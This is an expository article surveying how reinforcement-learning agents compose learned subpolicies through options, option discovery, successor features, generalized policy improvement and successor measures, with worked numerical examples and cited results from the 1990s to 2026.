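# Composing learned subpolicies: options, successor features and generalized policy improvement

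## Background: rewards, values, subpolicies and instrumental behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, and nobody shows the agent the right action in advance. In the simplest case, the agent trains on one task and learns one way of behaving, which may be of little use when the task changes. In composition, an agent that has already learned several ways of acting, called subpolicies (or skills in many papers), approaches a new task by recombining them, with little or no further learning. An agent's subpolicies make up its policy library.

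In *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020) trace work on transferring knowledge between tasks back to 1992, and the use of value functions to combine several controllers back to at least 1997.

### The problem an agent faces

Researchers usually model the agent's problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the probability of each next state given the current state and action), a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. For example, a robot that collects empty cans in an office could have two states, "battery high" and "battery low". It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when the battery is low, drive back to its charger. It receives a reward of 1 for each can, 0 for driving to the charger, and −3 if the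 battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. The transitions are probabilistic because searching on a low battery sometimes works and sometimes ends in a rescue.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still affects the future. For example, if the agent picked up a key earlier and there is a locked door ahead, the state must record that the agent has the key.

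A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every state (or a probability for each action). Following a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the return is the sum of that stream with later rewards shrunk:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The agent's objective is to find a policy with the highest expected return. Discounting keeps the return finite when a task never ends and makes learning less noisy because distant rewards count for little, but it also makes the agent short-sighted. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps only about 37% (1/e) of its weight, as Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*.

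Changing γ can change which policy is best. For example, consider an agent at a junction to which it returns every two steps. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, while going right gives a reward of 2 one step later, on the way back. All other rewards are zero. With γ = 0.9, always going left has a return of about 5.3 and always going right about 9.5. With γ below 0.5, always going left has the higher return.

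### Values, and how to improve a policy

Reward describes a single step, but a sensible choice depends on everything that follows it. The quantity that captures this is the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. Action values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R + \gamma\, Q^\pi(S', \pi(S'))\,\right]$$

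Here R is the reward for the step and S′ is the state it leads to. The value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of continuing from S′. This lets the agent learn before a task ends. After each step, it can move its estimate for the previous action slightly towards the reward it just got plus the discounted estimate for the next action. Over many repetitions, value spreads backwards from the rewarded step to the steps that lead there.

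Once the agent has action values for its current policy, it can improve the policy by acting greedily, taking the action with the highest Q in each state. The policy improvement theorem guarantees that the greedy policy is never worse than the old one, from any starting state. In the junction example with γ = 0.9, a policy that always goes left has a value of 5.3. Going right once and then always left is worth 1.8 + 0.81 × 5.3, or about 6.1, so the greedy policy goes right. It also goes right on every later visit, so its actual value is 9.5, higher than the 6.1 for going right only once.

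The proof uses the same reasoning. Taking the greedy action once and then returning to the old policy is at least as good as following the old policy throughout. Applying this argument at each later state shows that following the greedy policy throughout is also at least as good. If there are finitely many states and actions, repeatedly computing the current policy's values and switching to the greedy policy reaches an optimal policy after finitely many rounds. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) observe in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that most algorithms that compute a value function use this theorem in some way.

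The guarantee that the greedy policy is never worse than the old one assumes exact values. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the greedy policy can be worse by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε at γ = 0.9 and 200ε at γ = 0.99. These are worst cases, but agents with neural networks always work from estimates, so the exact guarantee does not apply to them.

### Why reuse what an agent has learned

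The most obvious reason to reuse learned subpolicies is to reduce the data an agent needs for each new task. In 2020, Barreto and colleagues wrote that an agent typically needed data equivalent to several weeks of uninterrupted play to learn a single Atari game, and they cited a study in which people reached the same level on some games in about fifteen minutes. They suggest that part of the gap exists because the agent starts each task from scratch, whereas people can reuse skills they already have, as a cook does when chopping and stirring for a new recipe.

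The other reason is that tasks often overlap a great deal. A whole family of them may share one environment, with the same states, actions and transitions, and differ only in what earns reward. Barreto and colleagues give the example of an animal for which water and food change in desirability as it gets thirsty or hungry, and that of a producer whose production line stays much the same while the prices of its goods move about. Nothing about how the world works has changed in either case, so relearning it would be a waste. What has changed is how much each outcome counts. (Successor features, which are predictions of what a policy will bring about, exploit exactly this split.)

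By their standard, transfer succeeds if an agent that has trained on more tasks always does at least as well on a new one as an agent that has trained on only some of them. Reuse doesn't guarantee this. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of reinforcement learning at several timescales, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) name two properties that make reuse possible. Modularity means that one can use the solution to a subtask without knowing how it works, and compositionality means that one can combine such solutions to solve many larger problems. Where both hold, an agent explores through purposeful sequences of actions instead of single actions, and it can plan far ahead in a few large steps, so the errors of its world model accumulate less.

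Where they don't hold, the library limits the agent. A ready-made skill for opening doors spares the agent from learning the motor control, but it may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. An agent restricted to its skills then can't get through, although one choosing each movement separately could have learned to. Single actions can always express the best policy, but a fixed set of skills may rule it out. In exchange, the agent finds a decent solution quickly, though often not the best one.

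### What there is to compose

"Combining skills" covers several different operations, and results about one of them needn't carry over to the others.

The most familiar way to combine subpolicies is to run one until it finishes and then start another, for instance walking to the stairs and then going down them. The standard tool for this is the option, which consists of a subpolicy, a rule for where it may start and a rule for when it stops.

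An agent can also pursue several goals at once. *Skill Machines* (2022) contrasts picking up a blue object and then a box with picking up one object that is both blue and a box. Running "get something blue" followed by "get a box" doesn't solve the second task, because the first subpolicy may well pick up a blue ball. Goals can also conflict. In an experiment by Barreto and colleagues, an agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid containing coffee and food items, and one of its tasks is to seek coffee while avoiding food. Its library holds one policy that seeks coffee and another that seeks food. Switching between them would not work, because the agent has to account for avoiding food at every step towards the coffee.

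The agent can also choose among whole policies. The same article describes a commuter who knows several routes to the office, including one that passes a café with excellent coffee and another that is shorter. On a given morning, the commuter compares the complete routes under that day's preferences and takes the best one, without having to blend routes or work out an order for them. The commuter can also repeat the comparison at each corner, and may then end up taking a route that was not among those they already knew.

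These operations can be combined in a single system. *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (2022), a survey, distinguishes modules that are active one at a time from components that are active together, and treats the two as independent dimensions. *Skill Machines* argues that long tasks with complicated goals need both. Many of the methods in this field use a mixture, with a higher-level policy (a meta-policy) deciding which subpolicy, or which blend of goals, to follow next.

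### Instrumental behaviour

Behaviour is instrumental when the agent chooses it because it helps to obtain later reward, not because the behaviour itself earns any. For example, someone facing a locked door might walk to another room only because the key is there. The can-collecting robot's trip to the charger is also instrumental, as is the first step to the right at the junction.

An instrumental state can have low reward but high value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a minimal example with three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental state has a reward of −1, and the goal state has a large reward M. The agent can reach the goal only through the instrumental state. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state, where it is usually delayed for a long time. Under the optimal policy, the agent therefore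 enters the instrumental state each time despite the negative reward, then moves straight on to the goal.

A designer who means to help might set the reward for the instrumental state at M/20. If leaving the common state takes a hundred steps on average, a full trip to the goal yields roughly M per hundred steps, whereas staying in the instrumental state yields 5M. The agent therefore stays there forever and, by the original reward, does as badly as possible. The theorem covers only this three-state case, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. Still, the example matters for policy libraries, because an obvious way to train a key-fetching skill is to reward an agent for fetching keys. If the agent later pursues keys, that reward explains why.

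The harder case is a step that no training task rewarded. "Never rewarded directly" is very different from "never useful for reward". Ordinary reinforcement learning often produces steps of the first kind, because the Bellman equation passes value back to whatever led to the reward. Key-to-Door, a standard test, isolates this effect. In the version in *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021), the agent first has 15 steps on a 5 × 5 grid to pick up a key, which earns no reward. It then enters a phase where it can collect apples for reward. Finally, it has 15 steps in a small room with a door, and opening the door gives a reward of 10 but requires the key.

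Agents can learn to fetch the key, though not reliably. Hung and colleagues found that a fairly standard agent with a recurrent network and no discounting learned to do so when the apple rewards varied little between episodes, but did worse as they varied more. The noise from the apple rewards obscured the payoff from the key. In *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021), a baseline agent likewise collected apples easily but never learned to pick up the key consistently, while an agent with a better method for linking late rewards to early events learned both.

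Hung and colleagues had the agent consult its memory at the door and add the value it predicts there to the reward of the much earlier moment it recalls. With that change, the agent fetched the key. It also solved a variant in which one key leads to a loss of 1, another to a loss of 10, and having no key to a loss of 20. The underlying difficulty of telling an action's effect apart from luck remains a research problem. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) address it by comparing what happened with a prediction of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently under the same random events.

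An agent may head for a key that carries no reward because it trained on tasks where keys opened doors with reward behind them. This behaviour alone is not evidence of anything special about composition. Such a key is an unrewarded subgoal, meaning an intermediate state the agent seeks although no training task gave reward for reaching it. A step that never led to reward in any training task is different, since ordinary training gives the agent no reason to seek it. A new task could make that step useful for the first time, and an agent trained on the new task from scratch might learn it in the usual slow way. A composed agent may have to act on the new task zero-shot, meaning without further learning, so whatever it seeks must come from its library of subpolicies and the rule for combining them.

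Does recombining subpolicies make an agent pursue unrewarded subgoals that ordinary reinforcement learning would not have taught it? If so, how does this happen, and do trained agents do it?

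## Options: treating a subpolicy as a single decision

An agent that runs its subpolicies one after another makes few decisions. It picks "go to the stairs", waits until that finishes, and picks again. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) used options to fit such choices into reinforcement learning with as few additions as possible.

An option consists of an initiation set, an internal policy and a termination condition. The initiation set contains the states where the agent may start the option. The internal policy picks the actions while the option runs. The termination condition, written β, gives the probability that the option stops when the agent arrives in each state. An option for docking a robot with its charger might start only where the charger is in sight, and stop when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. The docking policy then only has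 to cover states where the charger is in sight.

A stopping rule β that depends only on the current state cannot express "give up after fifty steps". Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow an option's policy and stopping rule to depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

A single action also counts as an option that always lasts one step, so a higher-level policy can choose between single actions and longer options by the same method. The agent's behaviour then depends on the option it is following as well as on the state. For example, when the agent is holding an object in mid-air, an option for picking it up and an option for putting it down may call for different movements in the same state.

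### What an option is worth

To plan with an option, the agent does not need to predict every step. It needs to know how much reward to expect on the way, where the option will stop, and how long that will take. Suppose option o starts in state s and runs for k steps, where k may be random. The return splits at the moment the option stops:

$$G_t = \left(R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k}\right) + \gamma^k G_{t+k}$$

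The expected value of the bracket is the first half of what Sutton and colleagues call a multi-time model:

$$r(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k}\right]$$

The other half covers the end states. It combines the probability of stopping in state s′ with the discount for the time taken to get there:

$$p(s' \mid s,o) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr(o \text{ stops in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps})$$

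Because of the discount, these numbers add up to less than 1 over all end states, and a slower option has a smaller total. What happens after the option stops depends only on the state it stopped in. The best value attainable with a set of options O therefore satisfies a Bellman equation of the familiar form:

$$V_O(s) = \max_{o \in O} \left[\, r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,o)\, V_O(s') \right]$$

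No γ stands in front of the sum, since p already contains it.

For example, if γ = 0.9 and an option reaches a doorway in exactly three unrewarded steps, then r is 0 and p is 0.9³ = 0.729, so the option's value is 0.729 times the doorway's value. If the option took three steps half the time and five steps otherwise, p would be the average of 0.729 and 0.590, or about 0.66. In both cases, a single update carries the doorway's value back to the state where the option started, while updates over single actions would need at least three rounds.

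Sutton and colleagues showed the effect in a grid of four rooms joined by doorways, where each move goes in the intended direction only two times in three. They supplied eight options, two per room, each leading to one of that room's doorways, and an accurate model of each. With the goal in a doorway, planning over these options found a complete optimal policy after two sweeps through the states. After the same number of sweeps, planning over single actions had assigned values only to states within two cells of the goal. With the goal in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could not solve the task, because none of them ends there. When planning used both options and single actions, values spread outwards from the goal one cell at a time for two sweeps, reached a doorway, and then spread room by room.

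When the goal is elsewhere, the doorways in this example are a means of reaching it. If the goal moves, the planner recomputes the values and may choose a different doorway.

### What planning with options guarantees

If the option models are correct, planning finds the best policy the given options can express, and the agent achieves the value it planned for. If all individual actions also remain available, that policy is the best possible one. Without those actions, the policy may be worse, as with the door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door.

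The guarantee covers the final result of planning but not its speed. Sutton and colleagues cite work in which adding options slowed planning because the initial value estimates were too optimistic. Keeping all the single actions therefore protects the final result but may lose some or all of the speed-up.

The agent can also learn option values from experience without a model, even for options it isn't running. Each step can update the value of every option whose internal policy would have chosen the action the agent just took, so one stream of experience can train a whole library of options. Sutton and colleagues proved that a method of this kind converges to the correct values when the internal policies are deterministic, the stopping rules depend only on the current state, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

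So far the agent has followed each option until the option terminates, but often it has no reason to. When the agent is partway through option o in state s, it can compare the value of continuing with o to the value of stopping and choosing again, and it should stop if that is worth more. Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent that interrupts its options this way does at least as well from every state as it would by finishing them, and strictly better from any state where an interruption might follow. The proof follows that of the policy improvement theorem, with an interruption in place of the greedy action.

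In one example, an agent crosses open ground using controllers that each head straight for one of seven landmarks. Running each controller until the agent reaches that landmark takes 600 steps in total. With interruption, the agent turns towards the next landmark before reaching the current one, and the journey takes 474 steps. The best possible path takes 425, so interruption removes about 70% of the extra steps without any new planning.

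As with ordinary policy improvement, the theorem assumes exact values, and an agent with poor estimates may abandon an option it should have finished. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich points out that an agent that interrupts options also needs high-level values in every state, rather than only in states where an option can start or stop, which requires more exploration, computation and memory.

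### Best for the whole, or best for each part

These results assume that the internal policies are fixed. If the agent also learns them, each policy needs an objective. In Dietterich's method, a programmer divides a task into subtasks and specifies when each one ends. The programmer also assigns each end state a pseudo-reward, a number for how desirable it is for the subtask to end there. Pseudo-rewards affect only learning and do not count towards the agent's actual return.

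Dietterich distinguishes two kinds of optimality. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest return of all policies that fit the hierarchy. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own rewards and pseudo-rewards, given the policies of the subtasks it calls.

His example of the difference is a robot that must leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. Each move has a reward of −1. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower door. The robot starts 4 moves from the upper door and 2 from the lower one. The "exit" subtask gives a pseudo-reward of 0 at both doors, so its optimal policy takes the nearer, lower door, for a total of 2 + 6 = 8 moves. Using the upper door would take only 4 + 2 = 6, so the robot's route is two moves longer than necessary even though each part of it is optimal for its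 own subgoal.

Setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 and −6, the true values of the two doors, removes the problem. But those values are correct for only one position of the goal. If the goal moves next to the lower door, an exit skill with these pseudo-rewards will favour the wrong door. Some procedures estimate the right values automatically, but Dietterich notes that they require solving the hierarchical problem repeatedly, which isn't always faster than solving the original task without a hierarchy.

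Dietterich nevertheless aims for recursive optimality, because the agent can then learn each subtask without considering the context in which it will be used. A policy library needs this property because a skill tuned to its own subgoal can serve many tasks, though none perfectly, whereas a skill tuned to one larger task may be best for that task but poorly suited to others.

Badly chosen subgoals can trap the robot in an endless loop, which is worse than a detour. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the second room ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most positions, the shortest way to end the subtask is to go back through a door. The robot then re-enters the first room, exits it again, and repeats this forever. Dietterich reports that such mistakes are easy to make and, in complex domains, hard to avoid.

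### Where options get their subgoals

When an agent with options heads for an intermediate state, its higher-level policy has picked an option for its value in the current task, and that option leads there because of what earned reward while the agent was learning it. The training signal therefore determines which subgoals the library of options can include. A cumulant is any signal whose discounted sum an agent predicts or maximises, whether or not it is the task's reward. An option's cumulant can also serve as its description when an agent mixes several goals.

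The simplest way to get subgoals is to have a person choose them. In the four-room grid, Sutton and colleagues also had the agent learn the doorway options by assigning a value of 1 to stopping at the intended doorway and 0 to ending up anywhere else outside the room. The agent learned all eight options from random movement, with no task reward. They left open where subgoals should come from in general.

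Much early work on that question looked for bottlenecks, which are states such as doorways that connect two otherwise well-separated regions. The agent is then rewarded for reaching the bottleneck. Some methods pick states that the agent visits often on successful attempts and rarely on failed ones, so the selection depends partly on a task's reward. Others examine only how states connect, so the library can gain an option for reaching a doorway even if no task has ever had a reward on the far side.

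Option-critic, a method from 2017, adjusts the options' internal policies and stopping rules to increase the task's own return, without separate subgoals. The library therefore contains options that helped to earn reward in training, and an agent has little reason to learn a step that never led to any. The method also has nothing to learn from until the agent finds some reward. Comparing discovery methods in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) note that option-critic struggles where rewards are sparse.

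Eigenoptions ignore the task's reward altogether. They start from the successor representation, a table that records, for each pair of states, how often the agent can expect to visit the second after starting from the first, with later visits discounted. An eigenvector of this table assigns a number e(s) to every state, and the leading ones vary slowly across the environment. In the four-room grid, the first informative eigenvector rises steadily from one corner to the corner diagonally opposite. The agent learns an option by receiving, at each step from s to s′, the reward

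$$r^e(s,s') = e(s') - e(s)$$

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the difference between the last state's number and the first's, so wandering back and forth gains nothing. The option stops where the agent can gain no more reward, which here is the far corner. Reversing the sign of e gives a second option that leads to the opposite corner.

Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, tested whether such options help on ordinary tasks. They drew ten random pairs of start and goal in the four-room grid and let a standard learner use the options only when exploring. Four eigenoptions were enough to speed up learning, and they did not hurt on any task. Covering options, a related method, did not help on any. Each covering option rewards the agent only for reaching one extreme state and can start from only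 a single state, so the agent rarely used them. With very few eigenoptions, however, an agent choosing at random keeps getting pulled into the same corners, and some other states become almost impossible to reach.

Bagaria and colleagues' agent estimates how novel each screen image is. When novelty jumps, the algorithm identifies the parts of the image responsible and builds a detector for them. A new option then earns a reward of 1 when the detector fires and 0 otherwise. One detector, learned in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, fires when the player has a sword and is near two skulls. In three sparse-reward tasks, with five runs each, the agent ended with higher scores than a novelty-seeking agent without options. In one of these tasks, the agent must fetch a key for a locked door and gets no reward until the whole task is complete. Novelty wears off, but the option stays in the library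 with its own reward, so a state that was once surprising can remain a subgoal.

### Option discovery in 2025 and 2026

Klissarov and colleagues wrote in their 2025 survey that it was still unclear what makes a set of options good, or for which problems finding one is worthwhile. Discovering options takes computation and often extra experience. Klissarov and colleagues argue that a discovery method should be judged by whether the benefits of the learned options outweigh the resources used to find them, and over how long a period.

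*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) provides the strongest evidence since then that they can. Its agent, Wayfarer, learns from screen images and builds on the same idea as eigenoptions. One neural network learns features of the game that change slowly as the agent plays. A second network learns two options per feature, one rewarded for increasing the feature and the other for decreasing it. A third learns from the game's score when to use an option and when to use a single action. All three train at the same time on the agent's own experience. The first network also has to predict which action the agent took, which steers it towards features the agent controls. Otherwise it could learn a feature such as a countdown timer, which changes slowly but would let an option collect reward by doing nothing.

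Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games that researchers had selected for their difficulty. They ran it five times on each game, for 200 million frames per run, with the same settings throughout. Its median score was 0.69, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human reference player scores 1. It outperformed two established agents that, like Wayfarer, have no world model and learn from one copy of a game at a time. It roughly matched DreamerV3, which has a world model and collects data from several copies at once.

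To measure how much the options contributed, the agent was also trained without them, with three runs of 100 million frames per game. The full agent's median score was 2.51 times as high as this version's, but its mean was only 1.21 times as high. The options clearly helped, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on how scores from the ten very different games are averaged. Another version used the options only for exploration and never learned their values. It was competitive in the games that are hardest to explore but worse overall, so part of the gain probably comes from treating an option as a decision with its own value.

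In *Private Eye*, a detective game, a single Wayfarer option led to a gun, a key item in the case, after 6% of the training. Reaching it with single actions takes about 600 correct decisions in a row. The option was trained only on the change in one slow feature, with no reward for the gun or the score. Discovery can therefore produce a skill that reaches a useful object without any reward for that object, though the gun may have been on the agent's way rather than its goal.

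Wayfarer's options also end with the same fixed probability at every step, rather than at a natural stopping point. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar switching rule to plan over sequences of policies. Useful options do not guarantee a good score. In *Pitfall!*, Wayfarer had options for crossing a deadly puddle and leaping over holes after a fifth of its training, yet neither it nor any agent it was compared with achieved a positive return. Bagaria and colleagues report as a separate problem that some of their agent's subgoals depend on things it cannot control, such as the position of a moving enemy.

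## Successor features: predicting what a policy will bring about

An option's model includes the reward the agent expects to collect while the option runs. When a new task changes what earns reward, the agent has to relearn this part of the model, even though the option still leads to the same places by the same route. Successor features avoid this relearning because they predict only what will happen under a policy, while a separate set of numbers gives the worth of each outcome.

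### Counting future visits

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed describing a state by what tends to follow it, so that an agent treats two states as similar if they lead to similar places. The result is the successor representation, the table of expected discounted visits from which eigenoptions also start. For a fixed policy π, its entry for states s and s⁺ is

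$$M^\pi(s,s^+) = \Pr(S_0 = s^+) + \gamma \Pr(S_1 = s^+) + \gamma^2 \Pr(S_2 = s^+) + \dots$$

Here $S_t$ is the state the agent is in after t steps if it starts in s and follows π. If the reward for a step depends only on the state in which the agent takes it, the value of s is the number of visits to each state times the reward there:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s^+} M^\pi(s,s^+)\, r(s^+)$$

Suppose a policy walks through three rooms, from A to B to C, and then stays in C. With γ = 0.9, an agent starting in A expects 1 discounted visit to A, 0.9 to B, and 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1 to C. If B gives a reward of 5 and the other rooms give none, A is worth 4.5. If B's reward disappears and C gives a reward of 1 per step, A is worth 8.1, which the agent can calculate from the same expected visits without walking through the rooms again.

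The table has an entry for every pair of states, so 10,000 states require 100 million entries. It also doesn't apply directly to continuous positions or camera images.

### From states to features

In 2016, Barreto and colleagues replaced visits to states with features. A feature φᵢ is a measured aspect of a step, such as "picked up coffee". A task is a list of weights w, one per feature, and the reward for a step is the weighted sum φ·w. With features for coffee and food, the task "seek coffee, avoid food" has w = (1, −1).

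Substituting this reward into the definition of the action value gives

$$\begin{aligned}
Q^\pi(s,a) &= \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots\right] \\
&= \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\phi_{t+1}\cdot w + \gamma\, \phi_{t+2}\cdot w + \dots\right] \\
&= \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\phi_{t+1} + \gamma\, \phi_{t+2} + \dots\right]\cdot w = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w
\end{aligned}$$

The last line moves w outside the expectation, because the same weights apply at every step. The remaining expectation is ψ, the successor features. Each component of ψ is the expected discounted sum of one feature if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. If every possible transition has its own feature, equal to 1 when that transition occurs and 0 otherwise, ψ is essentially Dayan's table with transitions in place of states.

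### Learning ψ and w

Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation in which the features take the place of the reward:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\phi(s,a,S') + \gamma\, \psi^\pi(S',\pi(S'))\,\right]$$

Each feature is therefore a cumulant, and the agent can learn ψ with any method for learning action values. It doesn't need w to learn ψ for a fixed policy. If it is still learning the policy, it uses the training task's w to choose actions and must keep updating ψ as the policy changes.

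Learning w is an ordinary regression problem. The agent records the features and reward at each step and finds the weights for which φ·w best matches the reward. With three features and noise-free rewards, three steps with linearly independent feature vectors are enough. However, an agent that hasn't encountered food in the new task can't know the weight for food unless someone supplies w.

ψ is the harder of the two to learn, especially with neural networks. The usual method adjusts the network to bring its prediction closer to a target. The same network produces part of that target (the estimate for the next step), but the method ignores how the adjustment changes it. As a result, learning can oscillate or diverge. In *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026) account for each adjustment's effect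 on both the target and the prediction. After training on a sequence of tasks, their agent had a mean return of 3.38 in a four-room grid, against 0.41 for the usual method, and 71.71 against 38.68 with a simulated two-joint arm. They ran each configuration only three times. Their convergence proof covers versions that draw training tasks at random, rather than the sequential version behind these scores, but the random versions also beat the usual method in all five test environments.

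### Pricing a policy on a new task

Once the agent knows ψ for a policy, it can compute that policy's value on any task whose reward is a weighted sum of the features. This takes one dot product, ψ·w, and is known as generalized policy evaluation. For example, suppose an agent has learned a coffee-seeking policy and its features are coffee, food and keys. In some state, its successor features for two possible actions are:

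| First action, then the coffee policy | Coffee | Food | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Up | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

On the original task, with w = (1, 0, 0), going right is worth 2.4 and going up 2.1. If the agent should now avoid food, w becomes (1, −1, 0), which makes going right worth 1.3 and going up 1.9. The agent switches to going up without having practised the new task. If it makes this comparison in every state, the policy improvement theorem guarantees that it does at least as well on the new task as the coffee policy would.

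Barreto and colleagues point out that evaluating old policies on a new task would normally be a poor use of computation, because many of them may be mediocre there and the agent could learn a better policy instead. With successor features, the evaluation takes almost no computation. An agent with several policies can evaluate them all and take the action with the highest value under any of them, which is called generalized policy improvement.

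### Predictions about things that earned no reward

The coffee policy's training task gave keys a weight of zero, yet the agent learned to predict 0.9 keys after going right. The Bellman equation for ψ contains the features but not their weights, so the agent learns to predict every feature, including those that have never earned reward.

The predictions in the keys column do not affect the agent's choices while keys have a weight of zero. Once a task or a higher-level policy gives keys a positive weight, the predictions influence its behaviour without further learning.

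The column's usefulness then depends on the coffee policy. If that policy often picks up keys on its way, the column can guide the agent to them from a distance. If it never picks one up, the column is zero except for actions that pick up a key immediately, so the agent gets no guidance until it is next to one. The keys column also doesn't measure what keys are good for. If a key opens a door with coffee behind it, that benefit appears in the coffee column, and only if the coffee policy would use the key.

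### Rewards the features cannot express

Some rewards are not a weighted sum of the available features. Suppose the features record whether an object that the agent picks up is blue and whether it is a box, and the task rewards only blue boxes. Blue balls and red boxes earn nothing, so the weights on "blue" and "box" must both be 0, which makes the predicted reward for a blue box 0 as well. Adding a "blue box" feature would solve this, but the agent would have to learn ψ for it first.

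The agent can still use the weights that fit best. If the fitted reward is off by at most ε per step, a policy's estimated value is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 10ε at γ = 0.9. Acting on these estimates can increase the agent's shortfall from the best policy by up to twice that amount (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025, *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*).

Another version of Shrirao and colleagues' method predicts how often each combination of features will occur, rather than the total for each feature, so it can handle any reward that depends on the features, including the one for blue boxes. But the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no feature, so twenty features have more than a million.

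The agent can instead discover its own features. In *Composing Task Knowledge with Modular Successor Feature Approximators*, Carvalho, Filos and colleagues (2023) built a network from modules that each have their own memory and produce their own features and successor features. Training reduces the errors in the action values and in ψ, and the difference between φ·w and the reward received. In a grid world with four categories of objects, the agent trained on four tasks, each rewarding one category. When it then had to collect some categories while avoiding others, it did about as well as an agent with hand-designed features.

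A network without modules, trained in the same way, predicted the training rewards about as accurately but did much worse on new tasks. When all four categories earned reward, its prediction error was 2.55, against 0.012 for the modular network, and it commonly picked up every object regardless of the task. A likely reason is that each training task gave weight to only one feature, so the error on that task depended only on that feature and the others could take any value. In a visually more varied game, no method, including the modular network, did well when the agent had to avoid objects.

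Features discovered this way come from the training rewards. If no training task rewards keys, training does not push the network to develop a feature for them, so the agent may lack predictions that a hand-written list would have given it. *Reward Bases* describes a model that has this limit by design, because it tracks only the dimensions that matter for reward. The model matches the successor representation on tasks with changing rewards, with much less computation.

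### When the environment changes

Successor features depend on how the environment works as well as on the policy. If somebody locks a door on the way to the coffee, every prediction based on the agent walking through it becomes wrong, and changing w cannot correct the error.

In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) write the environment's transition probabilities, like the reward, as a weighted sum of features, with weights for conditions such as friction or wind. The agent can then combine one learned set of predictions with new reward weights and new dynamics weights. When the dynamics differ from those the predictions are based on, the calculation is exact only for the first step, and the possible error grows with the difference.

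On unseen combinations of reward and dynamics in a grid world, their agent reached a policy accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 86.7% for an established method that assumes fixed dynamics. Training with varying rewards but fixed dynamics gave 86.8%, and training with varying dynamics but a fixed reward gave 91.3%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from experience with different dynamics. The method can still express only changes that are mixtures of conditions its features describe, which excludes a newly locked door, for example.

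### One policy at a time

Successor features describe one particular policy, which the review *Predictive representations* (2024) names as the first challenge in learning them. On a task that rewards keys, the coffee policy's value is what the agent would earn if it kept seeking coffee. The best policy for keys could earn far more.

Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, train a single network to predict successor features for many policies. The network receives a description z of a policy as an extra input. A convenient description is the list of task weights for which that policy is optimal, so the value of policy z on task w is

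$$Q(s,a) = \psi(s,a,z)\cdot w$$

On a new task, the agent can set z = w, so that the network predicts the successor features of a policy that may never have been trained. This works if the network generalises well between tasks. The agent can also evaluate the policies from its training tasks on the new task and use generalized policy improvement. When Carvalho and colleagues removed this second method from an agent of this kind with hand-designed features, it generalised much worse to new combinations of objects. Setting z = w is therefore not enough if the new task is far from the training tasks.

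In a restricted class of problems, the agent can avoid depending on a particular policy. Esterhuysen and Jonsson (2026), in *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks that end in one of several final states and penalize the agent for departing from a default way of acting. One table then gives the optimal values for any choice of rewards at the final states, as long as the rewards along the way stay fixed.

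### Predicting every state: successor measures

Successor measures return to Dayan's idea of counting visits to states, but in a form that also works in continuous environments. For a policy π, the density m(s, a, s⁺) gives the expected discounted visits to s⁺, relative to how common s⁺ is in the agent's data. The agent can price the policy under any reward that depends on the state, without a feature list:

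$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s^+ \sim \rho}\left[\,m^\pi(s,a,s^+)\, r(s^+)\,\right]$$

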